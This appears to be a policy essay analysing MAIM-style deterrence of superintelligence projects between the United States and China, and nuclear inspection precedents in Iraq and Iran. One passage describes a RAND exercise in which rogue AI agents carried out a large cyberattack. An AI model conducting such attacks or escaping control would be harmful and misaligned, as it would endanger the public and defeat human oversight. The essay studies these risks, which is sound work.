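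Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts allow months or years. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have hinted that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a devastating cyberattack on US infrastructure. They haven't said how devastating it must be, and no rival has tested the threat. Delaney gives a similar example from Europe, where Russia doesn't know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its jets but is still deterred.

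These examples are less helpful than they seem, because when a power grid fails or a jet crosses a border, both governments know that something has happened, even if they disagree about how serious it is. But two governments watching the same laboratory hand over its research to AIs could disagree about whether anything had happened.

### Poor sight of the rival's progress

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold explains why a rival's AI development is hard to monitor. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter more and can't be photographed. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model it had developed for much less than American companies were spending. Progress may also come in bursts that end before analysts understand them. A rival of the United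 States would have to monitor at least a dozen laboratories working on advanced AI, some at several sites.

Arnold's remaining difficulty is that spying is provocative. A spy who learns how close a laboratory is to superintelligence has probably also learned something about how to build it. The laboratory's government can't tell whether the spy is checking on the project or copying it. It may respond with secrecy and false information, which makes later estimates of the project's progress less accurate.

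Overestimating or underestimating a rival's progress could be disastrous. In one of Arnold's examples, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. The United States sabotages the project and China retaliates. If American analysts instead overlook a new kind of model, China might reach superintelligence unopposed.

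Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information makes conflict more likely, but say the problem comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. (Hendrycks is also the editor-in-chief of AI Frontiers, which published Arnold's criticism.) They are right that governments would misread each other anyway, but a government that has prepared for sabotage and announced that it is willing to carry it out will find it harder to wait for better evidence when a report is doubtful.

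### Pressure to strike early

Arnold describes a spiral in which each side fears that the other is about to attack. It could start even between two governments that both want peace. In an invented example, each government expects to lose 100 if the other attacks first, 60 if it attacks first itself, and nothing if neither attacks. Attacking first then makes sense for a government that puts the chance of being attacked above 60%.

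In a hypothetical crisis, China puts the chance of an American attack at 40% and waits. A Chinese laboratory then announces a breakthrough. Beijing expects this to alarm Washington, so it raises its estimate to 50% and moves air defences to its data centres as a precaution. Washington sees this, wonders what the defences are meant to protect, and puts its own forces on alert. Beijing now puts the chance at 65%. Each government's only reason to attack is fear of the other, and neither has made an obviously foolish inference.

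In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a 2025 commentary responding to the original MAIM paper, RAND analysts Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared something of this kind. Mazarr's later essay quotes their phrase for it, a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He adds that a state that reached superintelligence quickly enough could prevent its rival from attacking at all, which gives the leader a reason to hurry and the rival a reason to act sooner.

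Supporters rely mainly on gradual escalation to guard against this. As Delaney presents their case, China would start with cyberattacks and minor sabotage rather than missiles, and the two governments could negotiate before things got worse. This is plausible if recursion takes a year, but if it takes three weeks, a state that escalates slowly may still be in the early stages when its rival finishes.

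### Dispersal and hardening

A country that expects sabotage will want to protect its data centres, for example by spreading the work over many sites or moving it underground. Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM would still be useful, because protection is expensive and takes resources away from research. They add that if a country ignores requests for inspection and fortifies its data centres, its rivals learn that it is determined to win and can justify harsher steps.

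Other RAND analysts want governments to protect AI development from attack, which Hendrycks and Khoja treat as a warning sign. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the American AI industry resilient enough that nobody could hope to gain by attacking it. Mazarr suggests hiding, scattering and hardening parts of it for the same reason, and having the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI development.

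The disagreement is itself dangerous. If Washington followed Mazarr's advice and built bunkers, a Chinese analyst who had read Hendrycks and Khoja could reasonably take them as evidence of a bid for dominance. The two governments would need to agree on how to interpret hardening before either did much of it.

Mazarr's plan also depends on his prediction that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, so that no country ever gets a sudden and complete advantage. If he is wrong, a country might break its promise not to attack at the first sign that a rival is suddenly taking the lead.

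### Retaliation

Mazarr thinks neither country could hit all of the other's AI-related targets, which number in the hundreds, without using nuclear weapons. A smaller attack might only delay the victim's AI development while still giving it a reason to retaliate. Delaney warns that the victim may also believe the attack had a broader aim than the attacker intended, because the same data centres serve the economy and the armed forces.

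Rehman and colleagues make a more basic objection, that the threat gives a country little reason to stop its superintelligence project, because it loses the project whether it gives it up or carries on and gets sabotaged. Abecassis made much the same point. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can still steer a country away from recursion, the method most likely to provoke an attack. That benefit is real, but much smaller than preventing a race.

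They also say that MAIM does not depend on knowing who carried out an attack, since a laboratory that fears sabotage will be cautious whoever the saboteur is. This overlooks how the victim might respond. If the American government found its largest training run corrupted and could not tell whether China, Russia or a faulty cooling system was to blame, it might retaliate against a country that had done nothing.

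### Estimates, models and exercises

Delaney breaks the forecast into three claims and gives a probability for each, assuming the previous ones are true. He puts a 70% chance on China expecting American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. He then gives a 60% chance that China sabotages American AI development badly enough to delay it by six months or more, and a 60% chance that the United States backs down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25%.

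The same figures imply a chance of about 17% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China carries out the sabotage and the United States refuses to back down, though Delaney does not calculate this. On his numbers, sabotage leads to open confrontation twice for every three times it leads to American restraint. The probabilities are one researcher's judgment, and not all of these confrontations would end in war.

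Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper, treats the race as a game between the United States and China. It begins as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, though both would gain by cooperating. These invented payoffs, with the American one first, have that structure:

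| | China refrains | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **United States refrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States sabotages** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China refrains, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by sabotaging and 3 by refraining. If China sabotages, the United States gets 1 by sabotaging and 0 by refraining. China faces the same choice, so both sabotage and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had refrained.

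Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and the option of a pre-emptive strike, and each makes the rivalry less stable. The result for repeated play is a little surprising, because players who meet again can punish cheating, which in many games helps them cooperate. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds shared dangers, such as misuse or loss of control. For example, if each act of sabotage also lowered both countries' payoffs in the table by 2, perhaps because their laboratories then cut corners on safety, a country that sabotaged alone would get 2 instead of 4, and both would do better to refrain.

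A game like this shows which choices follow from certain assumptions, but not whether real officials share them. RAND has also run a series of crisis simulations, reported in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to the development of an AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought was left. Those who believed that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its normal procedures and left the least room for checking the evidence.

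In a second exercise, Robot Insurgency, RAND ran the same scenario four times with different participants, who played the president's most senior security advisers. A huge cyberattack was under way and the government was struggling to find out who was behind it. The attackers were in fact rogue AI agents. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants saw identifying the attacker as one of the main things they needed to do before they could shape an international response. Under a policy of sabotage, they would have had an obvious suspect and a prepared response.

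### Planning for strikes on China

On 27 August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, who had worked on national security in the Obama administration. The report covers how the arrival of AGI might affect competition between the United States and China. Its nine recommendations include talks with China and better tracking of AI progress. It also recommends holding an exercise on "when and how the United States might intervene" against a Chinese AGI project, and preparing to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first.

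The body of the report describes how a country that had fallen behind might intervene. It could sabotage its rival's systems by infiltration or cyberattack, and "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). Stokes calls missiles and bombs the most dangerous option, with the greatest risk of escalation. At an online event on 3 September, he said that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other parts of the government should start working out what they would need to know about a Chinese project to justify such measures.

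Stokes therefore recommended only preparing to decide whether to strike. An exercise might well persuade officials that bombing would be foolish. CNAS also weakens the case for bombing by arguing in the report that building AGI would not automatically give either country geopolitical dominance, and that China is not yet pursuing it as single-mindedly as Silicon Valley is. If CNAS is right, the United States has less to fear from coming second than MAIM's supporters suppose.

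Much of the coverage missed the distinction. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* attributed its headline's advice to Stokes. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public database of AI incidents, called the strikes a "recommendation". The site warns readers not to take its entries as the OECD's official views. A monitoring body that published a careful finding with a list of possible responses should expect similar coverage.

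Preparing a strike is also risky, because once officials have chosen buildings and weapons, a president in a hurry has an option that did not exist before. The TechRadar article also raises the question of whether China would be justified in bombing American data centres on the same reasoning. The logic of MAIM does not rule this out, and the United States is the more natural target while it leads in AI.

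### How Chinese writers responded

*Military strikes on China's data centers*, an editorial in the Chinese Communist Party-owned newspaper Global Times, called the idea a dangerous delusion and compared talk of attacking civilian infrastructure to terrorism. It stressed that CNAS has long advised the American government and that its co-founder Kurt Campbell later held a senior White House post. It expressed fear that such ideas could become official policy when think tank staff moved into government. It also warned that the global digital order would collapse if any country could label another's supercomputers or power grids a strategic threat.

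The editorial is more accurate than some of the Western headlines, since it describes the report as discussing strikes. But it misreads Stokes's remark about working "backwards from the science to the policy implications" as an admission that he had wanted to influence policy all along. Stokes was comparing AI to nuclear weapons, which policymakers also had to understand before they could plan for them. So even a private organisation's recommendation of an exercise produced suspicion and at least one misreading.

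The editorial ultimately urged international cooperation, and some Chinese scholars made a more detailed case for it. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that the American and Chinese governments should discuss AI safety in high-level talks because accidents and attacks involving AI can spread across borders. CISS was not replying to CNAS. The two countries' presidents had already discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

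None of this shows what Chinese leaders would do if they thought an American laboratory was about to succeed. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts mostly see a gradual competition, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Delaney thinks influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that today's methods will lead to superintelligence. If they stay sceptical, China is less likely to attack than MAIM's supporters predict, and the threat meant to restrain American laboratories is weaker.

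### Iran's attacks on data centres in the Gulf

In March 2026, during its conflict with the United States, Iran attacked Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. *Data Center Warfare* reports hits on three sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. According to TechRadar, the attacks took some American military capabilities offline.

The attacks show that a country much weaker than the United States could reach large commercial data centres and damage something its enemy cared about. They also bear out Delaney's warning about shared infrastructure, since buildings that served ordinary businesses turned out to serve an army too.

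These attacks are much weaker evidence about a strike between great powers. Iran and the United States were already fighting, so Iran did not have to start a war to carry them out. The sites were in two small countries without nuclear weapons, whereas a strike on a laboratory in China or the United States would hit the homeland of a nuclear power. Iran also wanted to hurt its enemy, and any serious damage would do that, while a state practising MAIM wants to stop a particular project.

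That is harder because developers save copies of a model during training, and if one copy survives elsewhere, they can resume as soon as they find enough chips. Cloud customers can also move to another site. Delaney's test is a delay of six months, and an attacker that destroyed one building might fall well short of that and still face full retaliation.

### Whether a monitoring body would calm the situation

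A monitoring body could help most in cases like Arnold's chip stockpile. Inspectors whom both governments trusted could visit the site and report that the chips were for a cloud service. Washington would then have no reason to attack, and Beijing would know that. In the example of the spiral, both estimates would fall back below 60%. The body could also investigate a cyberattack like the one in Robot Insurgency and find that no state was behind it. If it did enough of the monitoring, governments might no longer tolerate as much spying on their laboratories.

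In another model of the race, RAND assumes that governments weigh the perceived advantage of being first against the perceived risks. A trusted monitoring body could change both perceptions by showing, for example, that the leader was only a few weeks ahead, or that neither country's developers could control what they were building.

But accurate information only removes mistaken fears. If the American laboratory really is three months from a decisive advantage, China would learn from an accurate report that it has three months to act, and the United States would know that China had learned this. Both governments might immediately raise their estimates above 60%. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players know the payoffs and still sabotage each other. The body would need to offer more than information, such as a joint limit on training that it could check.

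Publishing only favorable findings wouldn't avoid the problem either. If the body cleared nine large projects every month and then one month cleared only eight, everyone would suspect the ninth. The body would do better to report on every project on a fixed schedule, and to warn the owner's government privately first so that it could explain or pause the project before its rivals reacted.

The body could name a project without helping an attacker find it, since satellites can already locate most large data centres. Inspectors would learn details more useful to an attacker, such as which building holds the crucial training run, where the laboratory keeps copies of the model, and which power line is essential. The body could withhold these details and publish only its judgment of the danger. Under MIRI's draft, however, the technical body must give everything it learns to the United States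 and China, the two countries most likely to attack each other's projects.

A recommendation to use force would make matters worse than a finding alone. The project's owner would learn from it that an attack had become more likely and that the attacker could claim expert support. Laboratories that knew the body could make such recommendations would also have a reason to keep its inspectors away from anything alarming, which would make its reassuring reports less reliable.

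Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that governments won't admit inspectors at all unless they fear sabotage. They may be right, but the threat doesn't have to come from the inspectors. States could keep their means of coercion while the monitoring body only reported what it found. A laboratory's government would then have a reason to admit inspectors, because a favorable report would be its best protection against other states. This works only if progress is slow enough to inspect. If a laboratory could go from ordinary research to superintelligence in two weeks, a monthly report would often arrive too late, and governments would again have to guess what their rivals were doing.

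## Nuclear inspectors whose findings were followed by attacks: Iraq and Iran

In Iraq and Iran, inspectors only reported their findings, and only governments threatened force. On three occasions, bombing began the day after an official document said that one of these countries was not cooperating. No inspector had recommended an attack. MIRI's team cites attacks on both countries as precedents for its draft treaty, but the cases also show that bombing can follow even when a monitoring body only reports its findings.

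### The inspectors' mandates in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, UN Security Council resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and its nuclear weapons programme. The Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find the chemical and biological weapons and the missiles and supervise their destruction, and gave the nuclear work to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). UNSCOM borrowed most of its experts from governments and relied on the same governments for intelligence. It could report a breach to the Council but had no power to decide the response.

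In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Its task was much the same, but its inspectors were UN employees. Iraq kept them out until November 2002.

### Butler's report and the bombing of December 1998

In November 1998 President Clinton ordered missile strikes on Iraq for obstructing the inspectors. He called them off when Iraq promised on 14 November to cooperate fully, as Inter Press Service (1998) reported. The Security Council asked the inspectors to report whether Iraq kept its promise.

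Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who led UNSCOM, concluded in his report of 15 December that Iraq had not provided the full cooperation it had promised and that UNSCOM could not do its disarmament work. He had asked Iraq for twelve sets of documents and received 64 pages in answer to one request. Iraq had blocked a search of an office of the ruling Ba'ath Party, and inspectors believed that staff at two other sites had removed the relevant material before the inspections. Butler also wrote that most inspections of sites already under monitoring had gone ahead with Iraq's cooperation.

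The IAEA, which had worked in Iraq during the same four weeks, reported that Iraq had given it "the necessary level of cooperation". In *Letter Dated 15 December 1998 from the Secretary-General*, UN Secretary-General Annan (1998) sent both reports to the Council. Without mentioning force, he said the Council could postpone a planned review of Iraq's disarmament, give Iraq more time, or hold the review anyway.

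American and British forces began four days of bombing on the evening of 16 December. According to the Iraq Inquiry (2016), the official British investigation of the 2003 war and the years before it, the Council was still discussing the two reports when the bombing began. Clinton called Butler's conclusions "stark, sobering and profoundly disturbing", and Prime Minister Tony Blair called the report damning.

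Britain also used Butler's report to argue that force needed no new authorisation. Its ambassador told the Council that an earlier resolution condemning Iraq had implicitly revived resolution 678, the 1990 authorisation to use force over Kuwait. On this view, resolution 678 permitted force once the report showed that Iraq was still in breach. Russia and China rejected the argument and said that only the Council could decide on force. Karnofsky's suggestion that Congress authorise action in advance would create a similar risk, since an agency cannot issue a neutral finding if a government has already agreed to treat it as permission to attack.

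### Whether Butler's report caused the attack

Clinton had cancelled the November strikes because Iraq promised to cooperate, and Butler's report was the agreed test of that promise. Blair wrote in his memoir, as the Iraq Inquiry notes, that Clinton decided to act after the report. If Butler had reported full cooperation, it is hard to see how the two governments could have bombed Iraq the next day.

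But they had settled most of the policy beforehand. The forces had been ready a month earlier, and the Iraq Inquiry records that Blair had authorized British participation by 15 December. Clinton also gave reasons beyond inspections, saying that backing down would destroy the credibility of American power and that the best way to end the threat was a new Iraqi government. The report probably determined the timing of the attack, but the two governments had already chosen how to respond if it was bad.

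Some critics accused Butler of helping to arrange this. Russia's ambassador, Sergei Lavrov, said that Butler had distorted the facts and that journalists had a copy of the report before the Council did. Iraq's ambassador complained that Butler had picked out five incidents from 300 inspections. Scott Ritter, a former UNSCOM inspector, told the New York Post that the last inspections were "a set-up" to justify bombing, according to Dixon, who wrote for a left-wing paper strongly opposed to the attack. Butler replied that the report rested on the work of UNSCOM's experts and "danced to no one's tune", as the Acronym Institute recorded. None of this proves that he wrote what he was told to write, but his decision to withdraw the inspectors on American advice, without consulting the Council, made the suspicion easier to believe.

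### American eavesdropping through UNSCOM

Three weeks after the bombing, Gellman (1999) reported in the Washington Post that Annan had convincing evidence that inspectors had helped the United States eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. Annan's spokesman objected to this description of Annan's views. Then Lippman and Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM*, quoted American and UN officials who confirmed much of the story. For nearly three years, the United States had intermittently listened to the coded radio messages of Saddam Hussein's closest security forces, using equipment that inspectors had secretly installed. In 1996 and 1997, inspectors carried scanners themselves, and couriers took the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for analysis.

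UNSCOM had a proper reason to listen, because it wanted to learn how Iraq was hiding weapons. But the recordings also contained information about Saddam's security services. According to press reports summarised by the Arms Control Association, this information helped the United States choose targets for the December bombing.

A second operation could not be excused in the same way. American technicians hid antennas in monitoring equipment and intercepted messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. UNSCOM did not know about it, and the information was unrelated to its mandate, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. Butler had denied in January that his team were spies. He may have been sincere, but the head of an inspection team cannot promise that its equipment isn't used for spying if a member government installs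 and runs it.

*Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections* (Crossette, 1999) cites diplomats who said the revelations made the inspection system less likely to survive. Iraq had already banned inspections after the bombing, and UNSCOM never returned. Annan later wrote that Butler's leadership had been "a gift to Saddam", because it helped Iraq claim, falsely in Annan's view, that it wanted to disarm and that UNSCOM was the obstacle.

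### Blix's reports and the invasion of 2003

UNMOVIC's inspectors entered Iraq in November 2002, while American forces were gathering in the region. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's argument that governments admit inspectors only under threat. A year earlier, British intelligence had expected Saddam to accept inspectors only if the UN suspended sanctions immediately.

Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, told the Council on 27 January 2003 that Iraq still did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament. On 14 February he said that inspectors had visited more than 300 sites and had found no banned weapons except a few empty chemical munitions. Iraq had not accounted for many weapons it once had, he said, but he warned the Council not to assume they still existed. On 7 March he said the remaining work would take months, rather than weeks or years. The IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei,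 reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme.

The invasion began on the night of 19 March. Blix's findings cannot have caused it, since he had asked for more time and the planning had begun much earlier. According to another part of the Iraq Inquiry, the British government decided on 31 October 2002, four weeks before inspections resumed, to offer ground forces for American planning. But on 5 February Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, had quoted the harshest sentence of Blix's January report to the Council as evidence against Iraq.

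In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, which the American-led coalition had sent to search the country, reported that Iraq had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. Iraq had secretly destroyed its hidden chemical stockpile in 1991, so it could not prove that the weapons were gone. Many governments had assumed that any weapons Iraq could not account for were still hidden.

### What the bombing of 1998 achieved

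In a memoir quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, Condoleezza Rice, the American national security adviser in 2003, wrote that the 1998 strikes had been more successful than the government had known. The Inquiry reports a more restrained estimate by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research organisation, that the strikes had damaged a limited number of workshops at half a dozen missile plants. The attackers also hit a castor oil plant that could have supported the production of biological weapons.

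The strikes therefore probably delayed Iraq's missile work. They could not have destroyed the chemical stockpile, because Iraq had already destroyed it seven years earlier. They also left Iraq without inspectors for almost four years. Iraq had obstructed the inspectors badly, so they might not have settled the question even if they had stayed. But without them, the American and British governments were arguing for war in 2002 with much less evidence from inside Iraq.

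### What the IAEA can do about a violation

The IAEA's powers in such cases come from Article XII.C of its statute, a treaty that governments signed in 1956. The procedure on the IAEA's website is as follows:

1. Inspectors report non-compliance to the director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 governments.
2. If the Board finds non-compliance, it calls on the country to put matters right.
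3. The Board reports the non-compliance to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.
4. If the country does not correct the violation within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off nuclear assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment.
5. The General Conference of all members may suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds vote, if the Board recommends it.

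The statute gives nobody at the Agency the power to recommend force or general economic sanctions. The Security Council makes those decisions. The inspectors and the director general may not take instructions from any government. But the Board consists of governments and decides by simple majority, so a formal finding of non-compliance is partly political.

The statute says the Board "shall" report non-compliance, so in theory reporting is automatic. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* contrasts this with the politics of actual cases. The Board first found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 but did not report it until February 2006. After its second finding, it waited fifteen months to report.

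### The finding of June 2025

The second finding followed a long decline in monitoring. President Trump withdrew the United States from the 2015 nuclear agreement in 2018. Iran kept to the agreement until 2019, according to the US Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026). It then exceeded the agreement's limits and, in February 2021, stopped allowing extra monitoring. Meanwhile, inspectors found man-made uranium particles at three places that Iran had never declared, and they accepted Iran's explanation for only one.

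On 12 June 2025 the Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, that Iran was in non-compliance. The resolution, quoted by the Deccan Herald (2025), cites Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate over the undeclared material and sites. The Board did not find that Iran was building a bomb. It postponed reporting Iran to the Security Council, and the United States, Britain, France and Germany called the delay a "final opportunity" for Iran. On 13 June Israel began bombing Iran, including its nuclear sites, and the United States joined on 21 June.

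Israel had planned to attack Iran before the finding. Its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said after the attack that he had ordered preparations in November 2024 and had first planned to attack in April 2025. On the day of the vote, UN Geneva (2025) reported rumours of an imminent Israeli attack and said that American-Iranian talks were due that weekend. Trump had also given Iran sixty days to reach an agreement, and he noted that the attack came on day 61.

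The finding could still have affected when the attack happened, or made it easier to defend. A few days into the war, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told CNN that the Agency had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a nuclear weapon. Iran's foreign ministry replied that this came too late. The criticism has some force, because a body that expects others to misread its finding should state the finding's limits when it publishes it.

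### The war of 2026

On 27 February 2026 Grossi reported that it was critical for inspectors to resume work in Iran without delay. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again the next day. They killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and struck Revolutionary Guard command posts, air defences, missile sites and airfields, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). An operation of that size takes more than a day to plan, and most of these targets were unrelated to Grossi's report.

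The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* notes that military action had now followed the Agency's findings twice. This is unlikely to be pure coincidence. The Agency reports on Iran about four times a year and the Board debates the subject about as often, so a critical document could appear on about eight dates a year. An attack on a randomly chosen day would have about a 2% chance (8/365) of falling right after one of those dates, and the chance of this happening in both wars would be about one in 2,000.

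That leaves three explanations. The attackers may have waited for a document to help their case. A crisis over Iran's programme may have produced both the documents and the attacks. Or the findings may have persuaded someone still hesitating. The last explanation is the least likely, at least for the decision to attack, because the evidence of earlier planning is strong.

### Iran's response to the Agency

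Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as a cover for their attacks. In 2024, it had complained that the Agency relied on false documents from Israel. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Iran's ambassador called a later Board resolution a "political tool" that had ruined confidence in the Agency's independence. Iran's mission in Vienna also said that the Board "embraces the aggressor as a member", in a statement carried by Tabnak's *Iran lashes out at IAEA BoG resolutions, rejects inspection*.

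Iran has an interest in discrediting inspectors who found undeclared uranium, but the United States does sit on the Board. In September 2026, after bombing Iran in two wars, it joined Britain, France and Germany in proposing the resolution that finally reported Iran to the Security Council. The Board adopted it by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Few courts would let one side in a dispute draft the judgment, though the finding may have been correct.

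Iran reduced its cooperation in stages. On 2 July 2025 it passed a law suspending cooperation with the Agency. Inspectors later returned for a time to sites that the attacks had not damaged, and in September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how to resume the remaining inspections. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that in November the Board passed another resolution criticizing Iran, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement.

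Even before anyone bombed it, Iran had responded to the Board's resolutions by restricting monitoring or expanding enrichment. After a resolution in June 2022, it had the Agency remove the cameras and other equipment installed under the 2015 agreement. After another in November 2024, it announced that it would start up many advanced centrifuges, which enrich uranium. On the day of the June 2025 finding, it announced a new enrichment plant. A finding can therefore start an escalation even without force, in which the accused country responds to criticism by letting inspectors see less.

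### What inspectors can see now

Before June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian nuclear sites almost daily. Since the 2026 war began, they have stopped nearly all their work in the country. They inspected the Bushehr power plant in September 2026, but it runs on low-enriched Russian fuel and is not the main concern.

The Agency does not know the location or condition of Iran's 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium, which inspectors would normally check every month. The uranium is enriched to 60%, close to the 90% typical of weapons, and could be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The Agency has also lost track of more than 8,500 kg of less enriched uranium.

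Inspectors had planned to visit Iran's newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025, but the bombing started that day. Seventeen months later, the Agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

In November 2026 Iran told the Agency that it could not even discuss resuming inspections while Trump was threatening further attacks. It also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear work, saying the money might tempt inspectors to spy. Grossi promised to protect confidential information. What happened to UNSCOM gives Iran some grounds to worry about spying, but the worry is also a convenient reason to keep inspectors out.

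### Whether force delayed Iran's programme

Those who think force worked can point to the damage to Iran's three enrichment plants. The Agency judged from satellite pictures that the 2025 attacks had significantly damaged all of them. In March 2026 the American director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, testified that Iran had not resumed enrichment. Grossi said in the autumn that he saw no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the bombed sites, according to *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*, an article in the London-based Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat.

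Critics reply that the attacks destroyed the best means of knowing whether Iran was building a bomb. Before the war, inspectors would probably have noticed within weeks if Iran had moved the highly enriched uranium to a secret site, but now they might never notice. Part of this loss predates the attacks, since the Agency lost track of Iran's centrifuge production after 2021, but it lost track of the uranium itself in June 2025.

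Both sides are largely right. The attacks wrecked equipment that would take years to replace, but they also left outsiders unable to locate the uranium Iran would need to build a bomb quickly. How long they delayed the programme depends on where that uranium is and whether Iran has centrifuges elsewhere, and nobody outside Iran can check either. A government weighing an attack on an AI project should expect the same trade-off, because the attack may slow the project it knows about but leave it unable to monitor whatever replaces that project.

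### How far a body can control the use of its findings

Inspectors had little control over how governments used their reports, however they worded them. Butler's report was mixed, but Clinton and Blair relied on its blunt conclusion. Powell quoted the sentence that suited him from Blix, who had qualified all his findings. Inspectors could not stop a government determined to attack, but they could decline to support its case. Blix's caution helped to deny the United States and Britain the Security Council's approval in 2003.

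The IAEA's Board could not delay an attack on Iran by postponing its report to the Security Council. The postponement was binding only on the Agency, and Israel attacked the next day.

A monitoring body has more control over its data. UNSCOM let governments supply its equipment, analyse its recordings and lend it staff, so it could not tell where the information went. The IAEA's statute forbids its staff to reveal confidential information. An AI monitoring body would need at least the same rule, along with its own equipment and analysts.

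Iraq and Iran accused these inspectors of serving the attackers, even though none of them could recommend force. Giving them that power would have done further harm, because the accusation, which was exaggerated, would then have been accurate. Iran might never have allowed near-daily inspections by an agency that could advise others to bomb the sites it visited.

A better argument for letting a monitoring body comment on how governments should respond is that it could then advise against force. Blix came close to doing so when he asked for months more of inspections, and Grossi said on the first day of the 2025 attacks that nuclear sites must never be attacked. But neither man needed the power to recommend force in order to warn against it.

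### Why AI would be harder

Nuclear work leaves physical traces. In a June 2025 resolution (IAEA, 2025), the agency's Board accused Iran of "sanitizing locations", yet inspectors had still found uranium particles there. Inspectors can also infer a good deal about uranium's purpose from its purity. AI chips and electricity use are visible too, but the same chips can forecast the weather or train a dangerous model. Someone can also copy the model and delete the original without leaving a physical trace for inspectors to find.

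The nuclear inspectors also worked with agreed definitions. Iran had accepted specific duties in its 1974 agreement with the Agency, so the Board could compare Iran's conduct with that text. By 2022 the Agency had dealt with six cases of non-compliance, according to VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna. The boundaries were still sometimes unclear. In 2009 the Agency's legal adviser said that Iran's refusal to hand over reactor designs was inconsistent with its obligations but was hard to call non-compliance in itself. No AI laboratory or government has accepted comparable duties to an international inspectorate.

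Finally, the IAEA has had decades to develop seals, cameras, sampling and routine accounting, and to learn from its failures. In 1991 it discovered that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme while inspectors were checking its declared sites. Governments responded by writing an additional protocol that gives inspectors more access to undeclared sites. Outside evaluation of AI is only a few years old. If an AI monitoring body accused a foreign laboratory tomorrow, governments would have no record of earlier findings to help them decide how far to trust it.

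## Financial blacklists as a model for AI

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in Paris sets rules against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons programmes. Three times a year, it publicly asks governments to apply "countermeasures" to the worst offenders, whereas nobody at the IAEA can recommend general sanctions. FATF's requests are not legally binding. It is the closest existing example of a monitoring body that recommends coercion, though only economic coercion, and several people want to copy it for AI.

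The leaders of the G7 countries created FATF in 1989 through a short paragraph in a summit declaration rather than a treaty. It has grown from 16 members to 40, including the United States and China. About 200 countries and territories have promised to follow its standards, and in 2005 the UN Security Council urged every state to do so.

### How a country gets onto the lists

1. FATF publishes 40 Recommendations. One is that countries make money laundering a crime, and another is that banks check who their customers are.
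2. Experts from other countries evaluate whether a country has the right laws and whether the laws work. The country then gets a list of reforms to complete within three years, under rules described by FATF (2025).
3. A country with serious gaps that promises to fix them by agreed dates may go on the "grey list".
4. A country with worse gaps may go on the "black list", which FATF calls the list of high-risk jurisdictions "subject to a call for action". FATF asks for extra checks on business with that country. In the gravest cases it asks for countermeasures, such as refusing to let the country's banks open branches abroad.
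5. A country leaves the grey list once it has carried out its plan and a visiting team has confirmed the reforms.

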